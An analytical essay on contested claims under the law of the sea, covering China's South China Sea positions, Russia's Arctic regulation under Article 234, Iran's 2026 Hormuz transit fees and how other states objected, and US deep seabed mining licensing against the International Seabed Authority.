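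The tribunal's reading of Article 121(3) is more vulnerable. De Lucia's *Constitution or Compass?* cites two critics on whom China has relied. Gilbert Guillaume, a former president of the International Court of Justice, accused the tribunal of disregarding the ordinary meaning of the words, the negotiating history and the general practice of states. Another scholar, Eisemann, called the result a "complete rewriting". The words "stable community" and "extractive" do not appear in Article 121(3). France and the United States also claim EEZs around remote islands where nobody lives permanently. That practice suggests that some governments expected a lower threshold, though it does not show that all the parties agreed.

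Admirers of the award defend it by its purpose. Chong's *Failing Rule of Law* connects the reading to protecting the common heritage of mankind and resisting unilateral claims, which is the kind of reasoning the critics distrust. The tribunal's definition went further than the wording required, but if a garrison with a desalination plant could turn a rock into a full island, any state with enough money could escape Article 121(3). The choice of test matters most for Itu Aba, because an EEZ around that island would have overlapped with the Philippine one and deprived the tribunal of jurisdiction over several of the complaints. It is hard to think of a plausible test that would help China with the bare rocks at Scarborough Shoal.

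### Four arguments in one Chinese report

On 30 June 2026 the China Institute for Marine Affairs, part of the Ministry of Natural Resources, published an assessment of UNCLOS to mark 30 years of Chinese membership. According to Xinhua's *China releases assessment report on UNCLOS* (2026), the institute complained that states were distorting the treaty's provisions and abusing its dispute procedures, and that courts were expanding their own jurisdiction. A few days later, Luo (2026) repeated the complaint about dispute procedures in *Read UNCLOS correctly to uphold justice*, published in China Daily, and stressed that the treaty was a package deal.

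De Lucia, a legal scholar, examines how the institute argues, not whether it is right. He finds that it uses four "registers", or styles of argument, each aimed at a different opponent.

| Argument | Opponent | How it treats UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters must keep to the words of a delicate bargain | The 2016 tribunal | As a precise text that needs protection |
| UNCLOS is no constitution for the oceans and has no general priority over other law | Anyone who uses it to override other sources | As one source among several |
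| The treaty's procedures and institutions have not become custom | The United States, which set limits to its continental shelf without them | As a source of rights that outsiders cannot claim |
| The common heritage principle for the deep seabed has become custom | The United States, which supports mining outside the Authority | As a source of duties that bind outsiders too |

A lawyer can hold all four positions without contradiction, because some rules in a treaty may become custom while others do not. De Lucia considers each position tenable and arguably strong. But strict fidelity to the text would leave China's claimed historic rights to fish and oil without support, since no article preserves them. The institute also accuses the United States of taking a "pick-and-choose approach" to the law, and Vietnam could say much the same of China, which claims its own EEZ and also claims resources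 in other states' EEZs.

De Lucia also connects the attack on UNCLOS's status as a constitution to the report's recommendations, which present China's Global Governance Initiative as a "strategic compass" for the oceans. If UNCLOS does not stand above other law, something else can provide overall direction. He concedes that Chinese official publications are almost obliged to praise such initiatives, so the authors may not have intended the connection.

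The United States also switches between kinds of legal argument. Its navy challenges other countries' claims under "international law as reflected in the Law of the Sea Convention", but Washington treats the navigation rules as binding custom and denies that status to the rules on seabed mining. De Lucia regards such switching as common in legal argument, not peculiar to China. In his view, the two powers differ mainly in how much effort they put into legal persuasion, which China works at and the United States neglects.

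### Russia and the ice-covered Arctic

De Lucia reports that Russia's foreign minister responded to recent interceptions of ships on the high seas by saying that the provisions of UNCLOS are not eternal. Yet Russia relies on one of them, Article 234, in the Arctic. This article allows coastal states to adopt and enforce non-discriminatory rules against pollution from ships in ice-covered parts of their EEZs. It applies where a severe climate and "the presence of ice covering such areas for most of the year" make navigation exceptionally hazardous, and where pollution could do major ecological harm. Elsewhere in its EEZ, a state generally needs the International Maritime Organization's approval to set stricter pollution rules than the international ones. Article 234 requires only that the state's rules have "due regard to navigation" and to the marine environment, based on the best available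 science.

Russia uses this power to regulate the Northern Sea Route, which runs along its Siberian coast from Novaya Zemlya to the Bering Strait. Ships must get a permit in advance and report on their voyage, and in difficult ice they may have to pay for a Russian icebreaker escort. In 2015 the United States objected in a diplomatic note that Article 234 does not justify requiring permission to sail through an EEZ or a territorial sea. It also complained that Russia treated international straits on the route as internal waters and made no express exception for warships.

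Russia has a respectable argument for some of this. A permit system lets officials check a ship's hull and crew before it enters ice, which is a plausible way to prevent pollution, although refusing a permit for political reasons would not be. The text of UNCLOS also gives Russia some support on straits, because Article 233 protects passage through them from several groups of environmental rules but not from the group that contains Article 234. The counterargument is that the drafters are unlikely to have overridden transit passage, one of the central concessions in the package, by leaving a section out of a list.

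Article 236 exempts warships from the treaty's environmental provisions, so Russia cannot rely on the article on ice to regulate them. A Russian law of December 2022 requires foreign warships to request permission 90 days before they enter internal waters on the route. To apply this law in the disputed straits, Russia has to argue that they are internal waters. It can point to a 1964 note in which the Soviet Union told the United States that two of the straits belonged to it historically. Russia thus relies on a historical claim for warships, as China does for its own claims.

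Melting ice weakens Russia's argument without any change to the article's text or legal meaning. Since satellite measurements began in 1979, the area of Arctic sea ice in September has shrunk by about 12 per cent per decade. Most of the route still freezes for more than half the year. If the ice season in some stretch falls below six months, Russia would lose its special powers there under the ordinary meaning of "most of the year".

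Russia could answer that broken, drifting ice remains dangerous and that more ships bring more risk of a spill. That argument fits the purpose of Article 234 but does not address one of its conditions. The article also does not specify how much ice counts as "covering" an area, over how many years to take an average, or whether to judge the route as a whole or stretch by stretch. A government that wants to keep its powers will choose the method that gives the most ice cover. The case for special national rules has also weakened because the International Maritime Organization's Polar Code has, since 2017, set common safety and pollution standards for ships in polar waters.

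### What a claim achieves after it fails in court

A state's officials can keep applying a claim after a tribunal has rejected it. Dutton reports that China's Supreme People's Court has set up a branch on a disputed island in the Paracels, and that Chinese authorities have prosecuted ten defendants from "a neighboring country", probably Vietnam, who had come to fish. In Dutton's view, such enforcement solidifies China's sovereignty. That goes too far as a statement of law, because the prosecutions came long after the dispute arose, but in practice the defendants were subject to Chinese law.

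Such a claim also lets a government keep denying that it has broken the treaty. In 2026 the Chinese embassy in Manila dismissed the award as a "political manipulation disguised in legal garb", according to the Inquirer's *Maritime council backs DFA in asserting 2016 arbitral ruling*, and the Philippine foreign ministry answered that the award was final and binding. The ministry is right under UNCLOS, but a third government that does not want to offend China can describe the dispute as a disagreement between lawyers. That would be harder if China admitted a breach.

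A claim can still be useful in negotiations after a court has rejected it. Dutton cites the analyst Lynn Kuok, who suggests that China's growing power may force Southeast Asian states to seek some accommodation with it. If the Philippines agreed to share oil from its own EEZ in return for calm at sea, China would profit from a claim that has no legal basis.

The form of a claim affects whether it could later become lawful. Russia says it is applying Article 234, so its permits for merchant ships could count as practice under the treaty if the other parties accepted them. China's claim to historic rights would need a new agreement or a new customary rule, and each year of protest makes such a rule less likely.

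China rejected the tribunal but is still bound by the treaty's procedures. UNCLOS requires coastal states to publish charts of their maritime claims, and China deposited its chart of Scarborough Shoal with the United Nations nearly two years before the Philippines did, as the Inquirer reported in *PH deposits Panatag Shoal chart with UN, despite China control*. Later judges can also adopt the tribunal's reasoning in disputes that do not involve China. According to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA Statement on the Ninth Anniversary of the 2016 Arbitral Award* (2025), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has already cited the award.

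## Protest, payment and silence by other states

A disputed claim stays disputed while other states object, but long silence can count as acceptance. A government that wants to preserve its rights must therefore keep asserting them, and some ways of doing so take far more resources than others.

### How governments object

| Response | Main cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic note | Little, unless the other state retaliates | The sender does not accept the claim |
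| Court case | Years of work, and a court with jurisdiction | Which side is right, as between those two states |
| Sailing through | Danger to ships and crews | The state still uses the right it claims |
| Joint patrol | Shared danger, and the trouble of agreeing on a plan | Several governments take the same view |
| Payment under reservation | The fee, and possible encouragement to charge again | The payer wanted to get through |

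Mohamed (2026), in *Buying Out a Toll, or Paying One*, concludes that no court or tribunal can hear the dispute over Iran's demand that ships pay to use the Strait of Hormuz, although a ruling would be the clearest answer to that demand. Oman is more exposed to legal action because it is a party to UNCLOS. If it helped to collect a compulsory fee, another party could try to take it to arbitration, but the arbitrators might decline to rule if they first had to judge Iran's conduct. The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding.

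Governments with navies can object to a restriction on passage by sailing through the waters it covers. The International Court of Justice approved of this in 1949 in the *Corfu Channel* case. Albanian guns had fired towards two British cruisers in the channel in May 1946, and Albania insisted that foreign ships ask for permission to pass. That October Britain sent four warships through to see how Albania would respond. Two of them struck mines, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held that the passage was lawful even though Britain had meant it as a demonstration, because Albania had no right to demand permission. But it also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by returning to sweep the mines without Albania's consent.

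The United States routinely makes such passages. Under its freedom of navigation programme, which began in 1979, diplomats protest against maritime claims that Washington considers excessive, and ships and aircraft then pass through or over the waters concerned. The programme challenges the claims of allies as well as rivals. The legal significance of a passage depends on how the ship behaves. In October 2015 the destroyer USS Lassen sailed within 12 miles of Subi Reef, one of China's artificial islands, in the manner of innocent passage. Critics complained that this implied a territorial sea around a reef that is naturally under water at high tide, although a nearby sandbank may generate one. In May 2017 USS Dewey held a man-overboard drill within 12 miles of Mischief Reef, which a ship in innocent passage would not normally do, to show that the United States recognised no territorial sea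 there.

Such operations have sometimes changed a rival's position. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the territorial sea off Crimea. In September 1989 the two governments signed a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, which says that warships need neither permission nor advance notice. Each government agreed to make its own law consistent with this interpretation. But the Soviet Union had a large navy that benefited from the same rule. A coastal state with few ships abroad has less reason to change its position.

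Joint patrols spread the risk among several states and make it harder to dismiss an objection as one country's quarrel. In April 2024 Australia, Japan, the Philippines and the United States sailed together in the Philippine EEZ. Their patrol contested any Chinese claim to control navigation there, but it did little to support Philippine fishing rights, since foreign warships may sail through an EEZ regardless of which state holds the rights to its fish.

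### Iran's charges from March to December 2026

Iran sought payment from ships before it had a law authorising it. On 24 March Rigzone's *Iran Charges Some Ships Hormuz Transit Fees* (2026) reported that Iran was seeking up to 2 million dollars a voyage from some ships, case by case, and that some had quietly paid. On 30 March the Iranian parliament's security commission approved a plan for tolls in rials. The plan also barred American and Israeli ships, and ships from countries that take part in sanctions on Iran, according to Business Standard's *Iran's Parliament panel clears plan to impose tolls on Strait of Hormuz*. ARY News' *Iran parliament commission approves Hormuz toll plan* (2026) mentions only the commission's vote, and in November the full parliament had still not voted on the bill that followed. Mohamed nevertheless describes the measure as a law that parliament passed, authorising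 charges of up to 2 million dollars.

On 18 May Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, which issues Iran's transit permits. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran floats ‘insurance fees’ and asserts control over Hormuz* reports that each permit covers a single transit within five days, along a fixed route by the Iranian coast. The authority also requires insurance, which was free when it published its terms in June, but it reserved the right to charge for it later.

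Iran officially stopped calling its charges "tolls" in the same month. After Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum to end the war, President Donald Trump declared that the strait would be "permanently toll-free". Stephen N R's *No tolls, just fees?* reports that a day later the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran did not want transit tolls but would charge for services. The memorandum promised free transit for only 60 days. According to MarineLink's *Oman Proposes Voluntary Hormuz Transit Fee Plan* (2026), Washington insisted that the memorandum required free travel, while Tehran maintained that it gave Iran the authority to supervise transit. The deal collapsed in early July, after Iran fired on ships in a channel it had not approved.

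A new bill reached Iran's parliament on 13 July, and the national security committee approved its outline in August, according to Xinhua's *Iranian parliamentary committee approves Hormuz Strait security action plan* (2026). On 23 August the committee approved the article on fees. Ships from authorised countries would pay for navigation, environmental, insurance and safety services, and under certain conditions for fuel, according to the committee's spokesperson, quoted in webindia123's *Iran approves service fees for "authorised" ships transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September the committee added penalties that would let Iran seize 20 per cent of an offending ship's cargo, or its value, and hold the ship until it had paid, according to The Tribune's *Iran Parliament Panel approves new penalties for vessels violating Tehrans Hormuz rules*.

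The committee finished its work on 27 September. Gulf News' *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a vote in the full parliament in mid-November. It would then go to the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation. Iran and Oman had by then reached an understanding on a shipping route, but neither had formally approved it. Cyprus Mail's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026) reported that in early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait to normal traffic until the United States ended the war and lifted its blockade of Iranian ports.

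### Why neither side's argument supports a toll

When Iran signed UNCLOS in 1982, it declared that only parties to the treaty could claim transit passage, because the right came from a bargain among them and not from existing custom. The United States, which regards transit passage as custom, contests the declaration by sending its navy through the Strait of Hormuz.

If the United States is right that transit passage is customary law, Iran can be exempt only as a persistent objector. Iran must have objected clearly and consistently, and other states must have known of its objection. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on bays could not in any case bind Norway, which had always opposed attempts to apply it. Iran can cite its declaration, which it made before transit passage had much time to become custom, and a 1993 law that requires foreign warships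 to get permission to pass through its territorial sea.

That record is weaker for merchant ships. The 1982 declaration would deny transit passage to states outside the treaty, such as the United States, but Iran now demands permits from ships of every flag, including those of UNCLOS parties. Iran also let commercial traffic through for decades. EJIL: Talk! quotes Baghaei himself as saying that the strait was open "from the time of Adam" until February 2026. This history makes it difficult to argue that Iran consistently claimed a right to close the strait or charge for its use, though it does not prove that Iran accepted transit passage in particular, since innocent passage would have let the same tankers through.

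Even a successful objection would not entitle Iran to a toll. Mohamed considers both possibilities. If transit passage applies, Articles 38 and 44 of UNCLOS rule out stopping a ship because it has not paid, and Article 42 does not list charges for passage among the subjects on which states along a strait may make rules. Its list uses the word "fiscal" only in connection with loading or unloading goods, currency or people in breach of local law. If transit passage does not apply, ships still have innocent passage, which *Corfu Channel* protects in international straits. Article 26 of UNCLOS and the 1958 convention on the territorial sea both rule out a toll in that case.

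Iranian officials rely on more than one theory. In November the committee's spokesman, Hassan Ghashghavi, said that the bill was fully consistent with both the 1958 and the 1982 conventions, according to HeadTopics' *تایید نهایی طرح مدیریت تنگه هرمز در کمیسیون امنیت ملی*. Yet Article 16 of the bill would make Iranian law the only law governing the strait, as Alsumaria's *البرلمان الإيراني يعلن استكمال دراسة مشروع قانون "تأمين مضيق هرمز"* (2026) reports.

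The change from tolls to service fees is a more serious legal argument, because Article 26 makes an exception for specific services, such as a pilot boarding a tanker at the captain's request, if the charge does not discriminate. Under the Iranian bill, however, a ship that breaks the transit rules could lose a fifth of its cargo, so the services are hard to regard as optional. Iran also chooses which countries' ships may pass. The Jerusalem Post's *Legal differences between US, Iran actions in Strait of Hormuz* adds the objection that Iran cannot charge ships for protection from a danger it creates itself.

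Golchin and Sadat Meidani, writing in EJIL: Talk!, think the dispute over tolls has obscured a fair question about who should pay to keep a busy strait safe. They point to Article 43, which says that states along a strait and states that use it should cooperate on navigational aids and pollution control. In the Strait of Malacca, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore ask ships for voluntary contributions to such work. In July, Oman proposed a similar plan to Iran with the backing of Gulf states. The plan could be lawful because Iran would not have sole control and payment would be voluntary. But Article 43 works by agreement, and it gives Iran no power to charge ships whose governments have not agreed.

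### What shipowners and governments did

Shipping companies split over the charges. In April the International Chamber of Shipping and Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, urged their members not to pay, according to Kurdistan24's *Fees for the Strait* (2026). Some owners evidently paid anyway. In June the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Ships paying up to $2 million under new maritime services plan* (2026) that some had settled in goods, services or cryptocurrency. But Iran has an interest in making payment look normal, and an undated Reuters explainer in The Straits Times, *Can Iran legally impose tolls on the Strait of Hormuz?*, could not confirm the status of any collections.

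Iran's charge is small compared with the value of the cargo. Reports in April put it at about 1 dollar a barrel, or 2 million dollars for a supertanker carrying 2 million barrels. At a late-November price of about 93 dollars a barrel, that is roughly 1 per cent of the oil's value. A US official put the insurance for a single transit at 64 million dollars, according to IBTimes Australia. That is about a third of the cargo's value, so it may be an extreme case, but a much lower premium would still exceed Iran's charge. An owner who pays Iran may simply be choosing the cheapest way through. American sanctions may deter owners more than the charge does. In The National's *Charging fees for passage through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the analyst Ryan Bohl expected some companies to pay if the fee was modest and they could be sure that Washington would not punish them.

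Many ships have crossed without asking Iran, often by a southern route along the Omani coast. The advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran estimated an average of 27.7 untracked crossings a day with American help, while a tracker that counts only visible ships showed about 5.7. The total of about 33 a day is 39 per cent of the prewar level, roughly consistent with a British naval agency's estimate that traffic was down 65 per cent. If these figures are right, about five in six of the ships that still crossed in November did so without Iran's permission. The group opposes Iran's government, but Iran's own blacklist also suggests that many ships ignore the permits. The Persian Gulf Strait Authority had listed 266 vessels for unauthorised transit by November, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran expands Strait of Hormuz blacklist to tugboats*.

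These crossings have kept the right of passage in use, but they are dangerous and expensive. The data company Kpler counted 55 attacks on ships between the start of October and late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Now Attacking the Fleet of Tugboats Keeping Hormuz Open*. The daily rate for a towing boat has risen from 18,000 dollars last year to 120,000, because Iran now threatens the tugs that rescue damaged tankers. Oil shipments in the week to 25 November reached 55 per cent of their prewar volume. Some governments have also looked for ways to avoid the strait. The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans to expand its ports on the Gulf of Oman so that its trade no longer depends on Hormuz.

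Governments also stated their objections. In March India said that international law guaranteed passage and that nobody could charge for it. Iran's neighbours rejected the Persian Gulf Strait Authority and told shipowners not to deal with it, and the United States imposed sanctions on it. In June allies led by Britain pressed Washington not to accept or normalise the fees. No single statement changed Iran's policy, but repeating the objections has some value because Iran could easily describe a forgotten objection as consent.

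The United States has weakened its own case against compulsory fees, because Iran can now answer an American protest by quoting President Trump. In April Trump suggested a "joint venture" with Iran to collect fees, and in July he proposed that ships pay the United States 20 per cent of their cargo's value for military protection. At late-July oil prices, the charge for a supertanker would have been about 34 million dollars, 17 times the highest charge Iran reportedly wanted. He dropped the idea, but in August he shared a picture labelling the strait "NEW US Territory". The official US position is still that compulsory fees are illegal.

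### How states bought out the Sound Dues

European governments ended a toll on a natural strait by paying Denmark to give it up. For more than four centuries, Danish kings had collected dues from ships at Elsinore, on the Sound between Denmark and Sweden that leads into the Baltic. The United States had accepted limits on the rates in an 1826 treaty with Denmark, but in 1855 it gave notice to end that treaty. President Franklin Pierce told Congress that December that continuing to pay would recognise a Danish right to treat a great sea route as closed. He declined to attend the conference that Denmark had called to sell its claim, but he was willing to contribute to the cost of making the Sound safer for ships.

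The main trading states of Europe settled with Denmark at Copenhagen on 14 March 1857. They paid a lump sum of more than 30 million rix-dollars, and Denmark permanently gave up the dues, promised not to detain passing ships and agreed to maintain the lights and buoys. The United States concluded its own treaty the following month and paid 393,011 dollars for the same freedom of passage and upkeep. Mohamed stresses that the powers worded the purchase so that nobody could read the payment as recognition of a right to charge, and believes states could do the same with Iran.

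The precedent fits Hormuz less well than this suggests. By 1857 many governments had signed treaties that regulated the dues, and generations of merchants had paid them. Whatever the final treaty said about recognition, Denmark was being paid to give up a charge that other states had long tolerated. Iran has charged some ships for less than a year, despite open protest. Buying out its claim now would reward a recent seizure of control, and the Kpler analyst Ana Subasic already fears that fees at Hormuz would encourage similar charges elsewhere.

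The price would also be hard to agree on. Some estimates put the revenue from formal tolls, shared with Oman, at 5 to 8 billion dollars a year, while Iranian officials have spoken of about 40 billion. Ten years of revenue would therefore cost between 50 and 400 billion dollars. Since Iran and the United States accuse each other of breaking the June memorandum, user states would hesitate to pay the full sum at once. Annual instalments would be safer for them, but a yearly payment to Iran for leaving ships alone would look a lot like a toll.

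### Does paying concede the right?

A shipowner's payments and paperwork do not commit the ship's flag state. A payment made under threat of attack does not show that the payer believes the money is due, and neither does a single payment by a government that states in writing that it does not accept the charge.

A government can protect its legal position by objecting to a charge even if its citizens pay it, as the United States did in a 1994 dispute with Canada. In June of that year, during a quarrel over salmon, Canada began charging American fishing boats 1,500 Canadian dollars for a licence to sail through the sheltered waters off British Columbia. The United States protested, and Canada suspended the fee within weeks. The following year Congress passed a law to reimburse the owners. In it, Congress stated that the fee had violated international law and cited Article 26 of UNCLOS, which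 the United States had not joined.

Reimbursement would be riskier at Hormuz, because it would remove the owner's reason to resist and give Iran a steady income. The Canadian fee also lasted only weeks and involved two friendly governments. The danger for an objecting state is that payment becomes regular and official. If it negotiates a discount, signs a schedule of rates or sets up a joint office to collect the money, it will find it much harder to claim later that it never accepted the charge. The 1826 treaty on the Sound Dues created this problem for the United States, which had to end the treaty before it could credibly refuse to pay.

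US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March that individual countries were making deals with Iran to get their ships through. Such a deal can be purely practical and concede no right to charge, but its text should make that clear. If a deal is secret and has no such reservation, later judges and ministers will have to guess what the government thought it was agreeing to.

### Notes without action, and states that cannot object

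The Chamizal arbitration of 1911 is evidence that repeated protests can preserve a state's legal claim, though some lawyers dismiss them as ineffective. The Rio Grande had shifted south at El Paso and left a tract of Mexican land on the American side, which the United States claimed partly on the basis of long possession. The commissioners rejected that argument because Mexico had repeatedly protested. They did not blame Mexico for stopping short of force, which would probably have led to violence. But the United States refused to carry out the award, and Mexicans had no use of the land for half a century, until Mexico recovered most of it under a treaty of 1963. The Philippines is in a similar position at Scarborough Shoal, where its protests keep the dispute open while Chinese ships control access.

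Repeated protest notes lose force when a government's conduct contradicts them. If a ministry protests every year against a permit rule while state-owned tankers apply for permits without reservation, a court could reasonably doubt which of the two reflects the government's view. A note also doesn't help a shipowner decide whether to sail next week.

Iran has given several governments a reason to keep quiet. By November a senior member of the parliamentary committee, Amir Hayat-Moghaddam, said that ships from India, China, Iraq and Qatar were exempt from Iran's restrictions, according to Shorouk News' *إيران تعفي سفن 4 دول من قيود العبور في مضيق هرمز*. He said that Iran wanted medicines from India and political support from China, and that it took transit fees from both but none from Qatar. If he is right, Indian ships are paying a charge that their government said in March nobody could levy.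 His account also undermines Iran's claim to charge only for services, because a fee that depends on a country's political usefulness discriminates between ships that receive the same service.

Qatar and Iraq rely on the strait for most of their energy exports, so they would risk a great deal by objecting. Their silence is weak evidence of acceptance, since a government whose ships pass freely has less to react to. But the exemptions divide the states that might otherwise act together.

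Oman has come under pressure from both sides. In June it told European officials that the prewar arrangement could not be restored and that ships might have to pay, according to gCaptain's *Oman Tells Allies Ships Going Through Hormuz May Have to Pay* (2026). In August Trump threatened to bomb the country over a shared fee proposal. Days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the two countries had agreed on how to divide the revenue, but Oman did not confirm it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Claims That Oman and Iran Have Reached Deal*. A voluntary fund would leave the right of passage intact. If Oman agreed to compulsory fees, Iran would gain the consent of an UNCLOS party bordering the strait, which it has lacked since March, though that consent could not bind the other parties.

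## Selective enforcement by the United States at sea

Merchant ships have long relied on the US Navy to keep contested waters open, most recently at Hormuz. Because of this reliance, selective enforcement by the United States can also weaken the law of the sea. A state practises selective enforcement if it has done much to uphold a rule but exempts itself, or if it acts outside institutions that other states treat as binding. Governments that it criticises can then point to its conduct, and they may expect less resistance when they break the rule themselves.

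Selective enforcement can be lawful. No state has to protest every breach, and a state that never joined a treaty does not break it by ignoring it. But other governments may copy a lawful exception in cases where it would be unlawful, or conclude that the enforcing state no longer cares about the rule.

### The American position since 1983

President Ronald Reagan said in March 1983 that the United States would not sign UNCLOS because of its provisions on seabed mining (Reagan Library 1983). He called such mining a "lawful exercise of the freedom of the high seas". The United States would still follow the treaty's rules on navigation and overflight, which he thought generally confirmed existing law, and would respect other states' coastal zones as long as those states respected American rights there.

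In *National Security Decision Directive 83*, Reagan (1983) also confidentially told officials to seek an alternative mining arrangement and to get allies and others not to accept the treaty's regime. That effort failed. Britain, France, Italy and Japan passed their own seabed-mining laws in the 1980s but joined UNCLOS after the 1994 agreement had rewritten Part XI. The United States also signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

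| Subject | American view of the UNCLOS rules | American practice |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and overflight | Custom, binding on all states | Challenges restrictions by other states |
| Continental shelf beyond 200 miles | Custom, which a state can apply without the treaty's commission | Published its own limits in 2023 |
| Deep seabed mining | A contract among the parties | Licenses companies under its own law |

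In December 2023 the United States announced limits for its continental shelf that enclose about 1 million square kilometres of seabed. Parties to UNCLOS submit such limits to a commission of scientists, and limits based on its recommendations are final and binding. The United States is not a party and relied on customary law instead. Its argument is reasonable, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that the treaty's basic definition of the shelf is customary law. The court did not decide whether the more detailed rules are also customary. Russia and China objected to the limits in 2024.

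A party that extracts minerals from its shelf beyond 200 miles must eventually pay up to 7 per cent of their value through the International Seabed Authority. The United States claims the same kind of shelf but has not accepted that duty, and it has begun to act on its claim. In January 2026, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), US officials asked for expressions of interest in mining leases off Alaska, in an area including the Chukchi Borderlands and the Canada Basin, both of which reach beyond 200 miles.

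### Licences to mine the deep seabed

In 1980, while states were still negotiating UNCLOS, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as an interim measure. The act treats mining beyond national jurisdiction as a freedom of the high seas, which miners must exercise with reasonable regard for other states' interests. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, issued four exploration licences in 1984. Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. As of July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no commercial recovery permits, which companies need to extract minerals for sale.

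In *Executive Order 14285*, Trump (2025) revived the act on 24 April 2025 by telling NOAA to speed up licences and permits "in areas beyond national jurisdiction". He cited national security and the need for minerals that foreign adversaries do not control. He also asked officials to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits would be feasible, so the order does not reject everything the common heritage principle stands for.

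Five days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for two exploration licences and a recovery permit. It wants to collect polymetallic nodules, rocks rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. The firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already had contracts with the Authority to explore there.

Until January 2026, NOAA required a company to hold an exploration licence before applying for a recovery permit. Its *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) now lets companies apply for both at once. NOAA reasoned that underwater robots and decades of mapping have made some further exploration unnecessary. Critics objected that exploration provides the environmental baseline needed to judge mining's effects. NOAA answered that earlier studies provide a foundation and that every application still requires an environmental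 impact statement. Of the 24,441 comments NOAA received, 24,156 opposed mining or the rule, though most of these were copies of a few letters.

The Metals Company filed a combined application the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. NOAA later certified one of the company's exploration applications. Certification comes before a licence and means that NOAA found the company and its plans adequate. On 30 September conservation groups sued. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had failed to give the public the documents needed to comment.

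It is unclear when mining could begin. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported that The Metals Company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December. But Van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, quotes Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, who promised the first certification of a recovery application within two months and the first permit within 12 months. The December decision may therefore be only a certification.

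Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the areas companies had applied for or obtained from the United States in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equalled about half of the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract with the Authority. Some of these areas overlap with contract areas or with areas the Authority holds in reserve, partly for the benefit of developing countries.

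### Does the Authority's monopoly bind a non-party?

The United States made its fullest case to the Authority's Assembly in July 2025. *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025) argues that Part XI is purely contractual and cannot bind a state that never joined, a position Washington has held since 1982. It also argues that states work through the Authority because the treaty obliges them, so their participation is no evidence that they think custom requires it. If Part XI were custom, it adds, non-parties would have a customary right to become members of the Authority, which nobody has ever recognised. The United States attends as an observer to protect its own interests and does not accept that this concedes anything.

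Older law also supports the American case. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States joined, lists four freedoms but does not treat the list as complete. The International Law Commission, which drafted it, left out mining beyond the continental shelf because it had no practical importance yet. If a ban on mining outside the Authority's system became customary law after 1982, the United States would have a much better claim to be a persistent objector than Iran has over transit passage.

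The Authority's Secretary-General rejected this position on 30 April 2025. In her *Statement on the US Executive Order*, Reis de Carvalho (2025) called it a "common understanding" that the ban on mining outside the Authority's control binds all states, including those that have not ratified UNCLOS. She added that Article 311 forbids the parties to amend the common heritage principle or make agreements that depart from it. Article 311 shows how much the principle matters to the parties, but it does not bind other states.

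A UN declaration of 1970 is better evidence for her view. It called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and said that no state should claim or acquire rights there incompatible with the international regime still to be set up. The General Assembly adopted it by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. If the declaration stated existing law, the American objections of 1982 came too late. The United States replies that its support for such resolutions was never acquiescence, and in 1970 nobody knew what the regime would contain.

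There is therefore a fair case that the ban on appropriating the seabed is customary law, but a duty to get a contract from one particular organisation is much harder to derive from custom. China's 2026 assessment of UNCLOS even helps the United States on the second point, because it denies that the treaty's institutional rules have become custom.

The United States still has to show that its licences do not amount to appropriation of the seabed. It can argue that a mining company, like a fishing company, owns what it collects without owning the place it came from, but a trawler does not need exclusive use of a 65,000-square-kilometre site. NOAA can keep other American companies off a licensed site, but if the United States tried to exclude a Chinese company too, it would in effect be claiming the seabed. Even under the American theory, licensing a site that another country's contractor has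 spent years exploring is hard to reconcile with reasonable regard for other states. The Metals Company partly avoids this problem because its own subsidiaries are the contractors for some of the overlapping area.

Other governments have mostly sided with the Authority. After the American statement, Brazil, France and China called on the United States to stop acting alone, according to Greenpeace (2025), which campaigns against seabed mining. Russia's representative also submitted a formal statement on the order. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate at the July session.

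They have found it harder to act on that view. The Assembly's agenda included a request to the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion on what non-parties' mining means for the Authority, but the Assembly apparently did not make the request. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports the WWF's complaint that the only significant decision, apart from the budget, was to give mining companies provisional observer status. The session also ended without agreed rules for commercial mining, which strengthens the American complaint that the Authority is too slow.

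The Authority has more power over companies that hold its contracts. In July 2025 its Council asked its legal and technical commission to look for contractors that might be breaking the rules. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that The Metals Company's plans largely prompted this inquiry. The company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries responded by challenging the Authority's procedure in the seabed chamber. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority has meanwhile extended one disputed contract.

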